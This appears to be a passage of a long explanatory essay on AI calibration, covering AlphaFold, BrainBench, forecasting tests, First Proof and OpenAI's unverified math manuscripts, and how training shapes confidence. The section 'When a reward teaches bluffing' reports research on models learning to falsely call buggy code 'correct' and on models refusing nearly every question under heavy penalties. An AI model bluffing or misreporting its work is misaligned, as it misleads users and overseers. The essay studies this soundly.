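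Proteins that switch between two folds are a harder test. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of thousands of predicted structures for such proteins. AlphaFold predicted the second fold for only one of seven proteins whose folds were not in its training data. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to rank the experimentally confirmed second folds low, so a user who kept only the confident predictions would have discarded correct structures.

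Predictions for ordinary single proteins have continued to improve. The assessors of the 2024 round of CASP reported in 2025 that the field as a whole had predicted the overall fold of every target correctly. Predictors still had difficulty with details such as irregular stretches of the chain, and with other problems such as RNA and some complexes of several molecules.

### Picking the real neuroscience result

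BrainBench tests whether a system can predict the outcome of an experiment. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but gave a different, plausible result, such as a decrease in a brain region's activity instead of an increase. Language models and 171 human experts then had to choose the real version.

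The models were right 81.4% of the time on average and the experts 63.4%, while guessing would give 50%. Experts who rated themselves among the most knowledgeable about the topic were right about 66% of the time.

Nobody asked the models which version they preferred. Luo and colleagues measured each version's perplexity, which is low when a model finds the text easy to predict, and took the version with the lower perplexity as the choice:

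$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Luo and colleagues used the size of the difference between the two perplexities as the model's confidence. The model was more accurate when the difference was larger, just as the human experts were more accurate when they reported more confidence. The researchers call this calibration, but a perplexity difference isn't a probability, so the result is closer to discrimination.

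A model could do well on BrainBench by remembering abstracts from its training data. To test for this, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorised text is much easier for the model to predict than its compressibility would suggest. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. The test is good at detecting word-for-word memory, but it is less clear whether it would detect that a model had been trained on the finding in other words, such as in a conference summary. The altered abstracts could also have contained signs of the change, such as odd wording. But the models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, without the background and methods, so they weren't relying only on odd wording in those sentences.

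Later work on predicting research results has been less uniform. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, but it tended to predict effects that were too large. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two ideas for improving an AI system would do better on a benchmark, a task closer to a working scientist's problem. A model they trained for this task was right 64.4% of the time on a set where human experts were right 48.9% of the time. OpenAI's o3, without that training, did no better than chance on the full test.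 Evidently, success at spotting real neuroscience findings doesn't always extend to comparing research ideas.

### Forecasts of events

The outcome of an event next month can't be in a model's training data. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probabilities from language models and people on questions that have no answer yet. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated from regularly updated statistics. ForecastBench scores the forecasts once the answers are known.

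In the institute's October 2025 results, superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, while the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Lower is better, and both did far better than the unadjusted 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. By extending the trend in a straight line, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs tournaments for automated forecasters, also found its professional forecasters clearly ahead in the second quarter of 2025.

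A Brier score combines discrimination and calibration, and the gap between models can be much larger on calibration alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 and a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at great length had comparable accuracy, but their calibration errors were 0.12 and 0.395. Only one model beat a forecaster who always states how often such questions resolve "yes". The test is slightly weaker than a live one because the questions had already resolved, so the tester has to trust the stated end dates of the training data.

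### First Proof

In mathematics, an AI system usually commits to an answer by giving a finished argument. First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, gives AI systems problems that its contributors have solved but whose solutions they haven't published. Most of the first ten problems were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger proofs, according to *First Proof* (2026).

The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the organisers tried public systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, on the ten problems in the first batch, from February 2026. The systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

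OpenAI tried the same problems with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially said that six of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. Six days after publishing the attempts, OpenAI reduced the number to five, because it had come to believe that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. If each claim had an 83% chance of being right, about one in six would fail, so the six claims weren't necessarily overconfident. But the episode provides little evidence about the model's own ability to tell which of its proofs are sound, because the company made these judgements with the help of outside experts. Its staff had also suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

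For the second batch, the organisers themselves ran ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and often have them criticise each other's work (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Paid experts graded the proofs, accepting those with at most minor, easily repaired flaws. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best harness solved six or seven of the ten problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The scores are ranges because some proofs were borderline.

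The four systems submitted 39 of a possible 40 solutions to the ten problems. They almost never declined to answer, so a reader couldn't treat a submitted proof as a sign that the system had found that problem easier than the others. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later turned the graded proofs into a test for automatic checkers. It left out all the solutions from one system, because each contained many errors, and the other solutions on which the expert referees disagreed.

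The third batch, in October 2026, gave systems a reason to stay silent. A wrong proof could receive a negative score, down to −1, while a blank counted as zero. If a right proof always earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a chance p of being right would expect to score

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p)(-1) = 2p - 1$$

and should submit only if p is above one half. (The real scale had values in between, so the threshold was only roughly there.) About 30 experts marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them, within two weeks of the tests. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results, in which a score of 0.5 or more counts as correct:

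| System | Main models behind it | Correct out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege declined five of the ten problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted (60%) were correct. GPT-6 Astra declined none and was correct on 70%, so declining half the problems didn't make Siege's remaining proofs more trustworthy than those of a stronger system. Declining may still have been the right choice for Siege, which might have failed on all five, but it submitted no proofs for them, so nobody can tell. At least one other system solved each of the problems it declined. First Proof (2026) found major errors in every proof Humanize submitted, which shows that a penalty alone doesn't produce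 caution.

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's underlying model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the batches into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed. Ten problems is also a small sample. A system that solves 70% of such problems in the long run would solve five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time.

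### The 722 manuscripts

First Proof's organisers knew that every problem in the latest batch had a solution of at most 12 pages. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts concern problems that nobody had solved, and checking the manuscripts has been slower.

The manuscripts form 372 families, each containing a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. Most came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The zeta-function result is an exception, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and people edited its write-up for readability. The success of the other manuscripts was already weak evidence for that proof because its claim is so spectacular, and these differences make the evidence weaker still.

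Reports differ on how many results have a machine-checked proof. The repository gives a figure of 42% of main results, or about 156 if each family has exactly one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half were released without full verification. These figures may cover different things or different times, but all three imply that OpenAI released about half or more of the results without a complete machine check. The company calls the manuscripts "raw research data", as Infobae reports, and concedes that some of the unformalised results could have flaws.

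Besides the three withdrawals on 7 October, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and one updated citation. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of 722, or 2.4%, but that isn't an estimate of how many are wrong, because some of the revisions were harmless and almost nobody can have read most of the manuscripts in a day. One sign error caused all three withdrawals, so anyone estimating the error rate would need to count errors by families of manuscripts and know how many families somebody had read carefully.

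Sources disagree about who found the sign error. According to Fakti, OpenAI says its own audit found it, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If the company is right, the withdrawals are stronger evidence about its internal checks than about how well the manuscripts stand up to outside readers. The later record includes other corrections. Infobae relays a report in The Conversation that some manuscripts had contained flaws that invalidated their conclusions, but doesn't give the number of manuscripts.

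Mathematicians have been slow to read the manuscripts for more than one reason. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. These complaints are about interest and writing, and a badly written proof can be correct. But they mean a false proof could go unnoticed for a long time.

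Mathematics published by people also contains mistakes. The company Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, so the theorem still holds. A fair assessment of the manuscripts would count proofs that need a repair separately from results that are false. No outside group has yet published such a count for the whole batch.

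That count may come sooner than the slow reading suggests. According to Quanta, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November that they could do it in 30 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that formalising and verifying the solution took 17 more. But automatic formalisation can fail. Quanta describes Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks as riddled with errors.

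Formalising the rest of the batch would test claims that the model made before the check existed. It helps that the repository keeps withdrawn and corrected versions. But a result that stays unformalised will remain ambiguous, because it could be false or just tedious to translate. OpenAI had avoided this problem in August by releasing only ten results and having the model formalise every one, as its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports.

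### How far the records can be compared

| Record | When the check came | Who chose the cases | Did confidence sort right from wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 | Within months at CASP, later for other proteins | Laboratories and CASP's organisers | Yes, with about 10% large errors at the top |
| BrainBench | At once, from published results | Researchers, from one journal | Yes, but the confidence was not a probability |
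| Forecasts | Days to months after the forecast | Question-setters | It varied by model, and overconfidence was common |
| First Proof | Days to weeks | Mathematicians | Little evidence, apart from Siege's refusals |
| The 722 manuscripts | Partly at release, otherwise still under way | OpenAI, after seeing the results | The manuscripts state no probabilities |

None of the samples is fair for every purpose. CASP can use only proteins that laboratories can measure, which leaves out many of the floppy ones. Forecasting tests need questions that resolve soon, so they measure accuracy about the next month better than accuracy about the next decade. First Proof's problems all have known, fairly short solutions, and a system would probably do worse on open problems of the same apparent difficulty. In these three cases, though, the developer didn't choose which of its system's answers to publish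 after seeing how they had turned out, whereas OpenAI did with the manuscripts. For mathematics, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes drawing open conjectures at random from recent papers and testing models on those instead.

Slow checking also distorts the record, because a false proof counts as an apparent success until somebody finds the mistake. Election forecasts, by contrast, can all be scored on election night. The low number of withdrawals in the first weeks after OpenAI's release is therefore weaker evidence than an equally low number of errors at CASP, where the assessors marked every prediction.

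## Why would training make confidence match accuracy?

AlphaFold's confidence scores were accurate on average because its developers trained part of the network to estimate its own accuracy, using structures measured in laboratories. Language models get no such training during pretraining, when they only predict text. But pretraining scores those predictions with a proper scoring rule, which gives a mathematical reason to expect the model's probabilities to be calibrated, at least about text.

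At each step of pretraining, the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, the first comes next with frequency p, and the model gives it probability q. The average loss is

$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

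The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest at q = p. With p = 0.7 and natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.765 at q = 0.9 and 1.389 at q = 0.99. The average loss is high when q is near 1 because the other continuation still comes up 30% of the time, and the loss then grows without limit as q approaches 1. The loss is also lowest at q = p when there are more than two continuations.

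A model can be calibrated without being a good predictor. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this for a rough kind of calibration. They consider multiplying the probability of every text above some probability threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the loss at a factor of 1 equals the gap between how often the model produces the texts above the threshold and how often they occur in the training data. If there is a gap, some other factor would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple adjustment. A model that gives every text the same probability also has no gap, though it has learned nothing about language.

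### Calibrated to text, not to truth

The p in the formula is the frequency of a continuation in the training text. If 70% of the relevant texts assert a falsehood, a model that predicts the text perfectly will be 70% confident in that falsehood. *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (Freiberger, 2025) uses the capital of Australia as a simplified example. Many people think it is Sydney, so a model trained on what they write might answer "Sydney", or be less confident in "Canberra" than it should be, although real models answer this question correctly.

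A single wrong answer doesn't make a model miscalibrated. Suppose that for each of 100 questions, 70% of the texts give the same answer. If that answer is true for 70 of the questions, a model that assigns it a 70% probability each time is calibrated to both the text and the truth. If it is true for only 40, the model is 30 points overconfident, and more training on the same text won't help. So whether a good text predictor is also calibrated to the truth depends on how closely the share of writers who give an answer matches how often such answers are true.

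Some of the theory in this area defines hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia then "hallucinates" if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, whether or not they are true.

A calibrated model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. Kalai and colleagues use the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one with only pretraining) to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument rests on Alan Turing's estimate, in which the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that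 the next item will be new.

These errors need not be confident. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But when it answers, it has to print one date, and the reader doesn't see the probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates. A reader could tell that the model was guessing by comparing the three answers, but not from any single answer.

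### From the next token to the whole answer

The argument so far is about tokens, but a user wants to know whether an answer is right, however it is phrased. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, explains how calibration on tokens could lead to calibration on meaning. The study samples several answers to each question and groups those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model is right if that group's answer is right. The model is semantically calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence over a set of questions.

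Suppose a model is 70% confident in this sense on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making every phrasing in the largest group less probable, so that the group's total falls to 60%. By the formula above, this would reduce the average loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Others have proved only weaker versions of this assumption.

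The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The model writes one token at a time, and an answer that means "Paris" may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". To make all of these answers less probable, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token. At that point it needs an estimate of how likely its own answer is to be Paris, whether or not Paris is correct. Under the theory, a base model that can make such estimates should be semantically calibrated on familiar kinds of questions.

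Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, using models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question from two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated. The small models were less accurate than the large ones but about as well calibrated, which fits the theory because the condition doesn't include ability.

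Reasoning before answering broke the calibration on maths problems, also as predicted, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem. The base models became underconfident. For example, if 60 of 100 samples reach the right answer and the other 40 are spread across many wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 60%. If most questions go this way, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it.

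The researchers also tested the condition directly by training small add-ons for five base models to immediately predict the distribution of answers each model would give to a grade-school maths problem. The models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, although it comes from a single family of models and one set of problems. The researchers place common misconceptions outside the theory's scope.

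Whether confidence matches accuracy also depends on when developers stop training. Image classifiers are often badly overconfident, even though developers commonly train them with the same kind of loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers continuing to train for better accuracy after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Developers of language models usually stop before that point.

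### What post-training changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plots the model's accuracy against its token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning but much less closely afterwards.

A small calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. In reinforcement learning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model gives answer A with probability q, its expected reward is

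$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with a 40% chance, and a model scores one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. If the model gives A with probability q, its expected score is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Giving A 60% of the time, which minimizes log loss, would score 0.52 on average, while always giving A would score 0.60. A user with a single question wants the model to choose the likelier answer. But then all the model's samples agree on an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, so their agreement no longer measures the model's uncertainty.

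If the change of objective causes the miscalibration, post-training that keeps the log loss should harm calibration less. Supervised fine-tuning keeps it, since it trains a model to predict example answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a different loss, based on which of two answers people preferred. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B model with a version given supervised fine-tuning and a version given supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

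*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows a Llama-based model through one more stage of training, which uses verifiable rewards. The rate of confident errors was 3.83% after that stage, which is 37% higher than after DPO and 13.7 times the base model's rate. Evidently, checking answers automatically does not prevent overconfidence if the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a smaller effect in Qwen3-8B. Training on maths problems made the model more accurate, but a measure of its overconfidence on a competition test rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

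Reward may not be the only cause of overconfidence. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) proposes that confidence rises partly because a model represents different inputs in similar ways. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points to the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user. The answer is worded the same in both cases, so its content can't explain this part of the overconfidence.

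Post-training also does not necessarily erase the information that a calibrated answer would need. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of base models that corresponds to confidence. Adding that direction to the activity of the chat versions changed the confidence they stated, in all three model families tested. The chat models may therefore still have the signal but fail to use it when they produce a number. If so, damage to one confidence signal need not spread to the others, which would help explain why the reasoning models, despite their heavy reinforcement learning, did better than the chat models on LifeEval, the life-expectancy test.

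### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading, including Humanity's Last Exam.

Their alternative is to penalise wrong answers, as First Proof did in its third batch, but to announce a confidence target t with each question and set the penalty by it: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect

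$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, and should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same answer has an expected score of +0.6.

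Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. On 60 of them each has a 95% chance of being right, and on the other 40 a 30% chance. One model answers everything and the other abstains on the 40 hard questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Ordinary score | Score with t = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers everything | 69 | 31 | 69 | −24 |
| Abstains on the hard 40 | 57 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

A leaderboard with ordinary grading ranks the first model higher, although it makes ten times as many errors. A developer who trains or selects models for that leaderboard will tend to get models like the first one.

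This argument is better at explaining why models rarely abstain than why they are overconfident. Ordinary grading gives a right answer one point whether the model calls it 60% likely or certain, so a model could guess at every question and lose no points, however accurate or inaccurate its stated probabilities were. The incentive argument and benchmark survey that Kalai and colleagues rely on also don't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from such grading.

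Training one model to follow whatever confidence target the user names has been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) reports that models in earlier attempts failed to distinguish one target from another. It also reports the first success, achieved with a reward that leaves the condition for answering unchanged and a schedule that keeps training stable.

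### Paying for an accurate confidence number

Another remedy is to have the model state a probability and to reward it for stating the right one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence q, the reward is

$$R = C - (q - C)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

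where p is the chance that the answer is right. For any given answer, the best confidence to state is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

Using the log loss here, as in pretraining, would be a mistake because a model could get more reward for writing nonsense than for attempting a hard question. With a log penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that penalties with a suitable upper limit, such as the Brier penalty, avoid this problem.

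They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose answers depend on combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs the model would need. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, maths, common sense and science:

| | Right, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Right, other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
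| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model with the ordinary reward was wrong on 37% of the similar questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, as it would if it claimed to be certain every time. Its AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance. The Brier penalty fixed most of this on similar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. When the researchers trained on maths instead, the calibration error on maths problems was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.26 with the ordinary reward.

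The base model's row qualifies the Apple findings. Base models can be well calibrated when a tester measures their confidence by sampling, but this one was badly overconfident when asked to state a number. Pretraining scores the probability a model assigns to the text that comes next, and it scores a written "95%" the same way, not by whether the model is right 95% of the time.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two other recently proposed calibration rewards aren't proper scoring rules, so they need not lead to calibration. One penalises the absolute gap between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. Without the smoothing, a model that is right 60% of the time would have an average gap of 0.48 if it stated 60% confidence but only 0.40 if it stated 100%, so the penalty would favour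 overconfidence.

A developer can also focus too narrowly on calibration and make the model less accurate. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that cut a DPO-trained model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024. But when the researchers trained only to minimise calibration error, it fell almost to zero while accuracy dropped to 25%, the level of random guessing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* likewise reports that existing calibration methods lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, so the small loss of accuracy that Damani and colleagues report may not be typical.

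### When a reward teaches bluffing

All these rewards need a person or program to mark the answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a case where a program can confirm one verdict but not the other. A model reads a Python function and calls it either correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can check that input. No test can confirm that a function is correct, so the model is always rewarded for answering "correct", even when the function is buggy.

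Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for an input that really does expose a bug, and p the model's success rate at finding such inputs. On a buggy function, the bluff earns b and an attempt to find the bug earns p × r on average. Bottman and Oblomkov's basic prediction is that the model will remain willing to report bugs if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. If the reward for "correct" is 1, the reward for a successful bug report should therefore be more than 1.36. They tested the rule on code, logic puzzles and school maths problems. None of the runs above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, but most of the runs far enough below it did.

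Training the model to say "correct" about correct functions also makes it readier to say "correct" about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this effect, so that a training step reduces bluffing only when the ratio, with a suitably weighted success rate, exceeds 1 + κ. The effect is strong at first and fades as the model settles on the right verdict for the correct functions. In runs slightly above the threshold, bluffing therefore tends to increase before it decreases. On code, bug reports almost disappeared before recovering.

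Practice also complicates matters by raising p, the model's success rate. On the logic puzzles, four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 moved towards bluffing, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest verdicts. They recovered because the model's success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better attempts no longer increased it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker kept reporting honestly and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs ended up bluffing.

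A larger reward for bug reports isn't always better. At a ratio of 2, the two code models labelled 79% and 78% of correct functions as correct at the end of training. At a ratio of 3, they labelled only 45% and 52% as correct, because they had learned to report bugs that weren't there. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and a working checker, then reducing the reward once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the reduced reward. The same model fell to between 4% and 15% when trained at that reward from the start.

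The same arithmetic shows how penalties for wrong answers can teach a model to say "I don't know" to almost everything. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with accuracy p then scores better on average by never answering than by always answering if λ is above p/(1 − p). For a model that solved 70.1% of a set of school maths problems, this threshold is about 2.3. A 90% confidence target requires a penalty of 9, which is far above the threshold, and the ratio of the model's accuracy to the target is 0.78. In both runs at that ratio, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. In principle, it should have stopped answering only those where its chance of success was below 90%. In a run with a ratio of 0.94, the penalty was still above the threshold, but the model kept answering.

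Bottman and Oblomkov worked with small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of their results rest on one or two runs. It is unknown whether the same thresholds hold for much larger models. But the situation they studied is common. A reward that gives some credit to a proof no one has fully checked is the same kind of reward as the one for "correct".

### Why unfamiliar questions are different

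The log loss explains well why a base model is calibrated when it answers familiar questions directly and its confidence is measured from its probabilities or samples. After post-training, calibration depends on what that training rewarded. Both the loss and the reward are averages over the training questions, so questions that are rare in training have little influence on either.

Suppose one training question in 10,000 resembled the open conjectures in geometric analysis, on which the model averaged 62% confidence and succeeded 10% of the time. Correcting that overconfidence would reduce the log loss on each such question by about 0.59, but the average loss across all training questions by only 0.00006. If no training question resembled those conjectures, the correction would not reduce the training loss.

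A model can also be calibrated on a mixed set of questions and still be overconfident on part of it, as in the earlier example of 200 easy and 200 hard questions. Training could remove that error only if the model could learn to tell easy questions from hard ones and the training data included enough of both.

The benefit of training can shrink quickly when the questions change. With the Brier penalty used by Damani and colleagues, calibration error was 0.03 on questions like those in training and 0.21 on the six other sets. Those sets contained ordinary questions with known answers, which are presumably much closer to the training questions than an unsolved problem in mathematics is.

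A tester can check the condition proposed by Nakkiran and colleagues without an answer key, which is an unusual advantage in hard domains. The tester only has to compare the model's prediction of its own answers with the answers it then gives. But we should expect even a model that meets the condition to be calibrated only on questions like those in its pretraining text. For an open problem, the tester would need some other way to show that the problem resembles those questions.

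## How can a system be more accurate than the data it learned from?

A language model can be more accurate than the people it learned from, even though a model that predicted human text perfectly would repeat people's mistakes as often as people make them. Different people's mistakes can cancel out, training data can record measurements instead of opinions, and a system can try out answers and use an automatic check to learn which ones work.

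### When errors cancel out

Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

On average, 60.6 people answer correctly, and chance typically shifts that number by about five, so it rarely falls below 51. The Marquis de Condorcet published a general version of this result in 1785.

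The calculation assumes that people don't tend to go wrong on the same questions. Suppose instead that one question in five involves a misconception so common that each person has only a 40% chance of being right:

| Questions | One person right | Majority of 101 right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (80%) | 60% | 98% |
| Misconception (20%) | 40% | 2% |
| All | 56% | 79% |

The majority is still more accurate overall than a single person, but it is wrong on nearly all the misconception questions. You can't detect these errors from the vote, because about 60 people choose the false answer to a misconception question, just as about 60 choose the true answer to an ordinary one. Asking more people would hardly help, since even an enormous crowd would get every misconception question wrong and score 80%.

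A language model that learned from these people's answers would give the two options probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it then picked answers with those probabilities, it would be right no more often than one person. To give the majority's answer, it has to favour the likelier option. Developers and users can make it do so by lowering the temperature τ, a setting that turns each probability p(y) into

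$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the 60% unchanged, 0.5 raises it to 69%, and 0.1 raises it to 98%. On a misconception question, the favoured answer is false, so someone who measured the model's confidence by sampling it repeatedly at a temperature of 0.1 would find it nearly certain of the false answer.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

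In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could play better chess than the players it imitated. They trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of online games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The transcripts included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

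Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. The researchers had proved that a model that reproduces the average of its sources can't beat the best of them if all the sources answer the same questions equally often.

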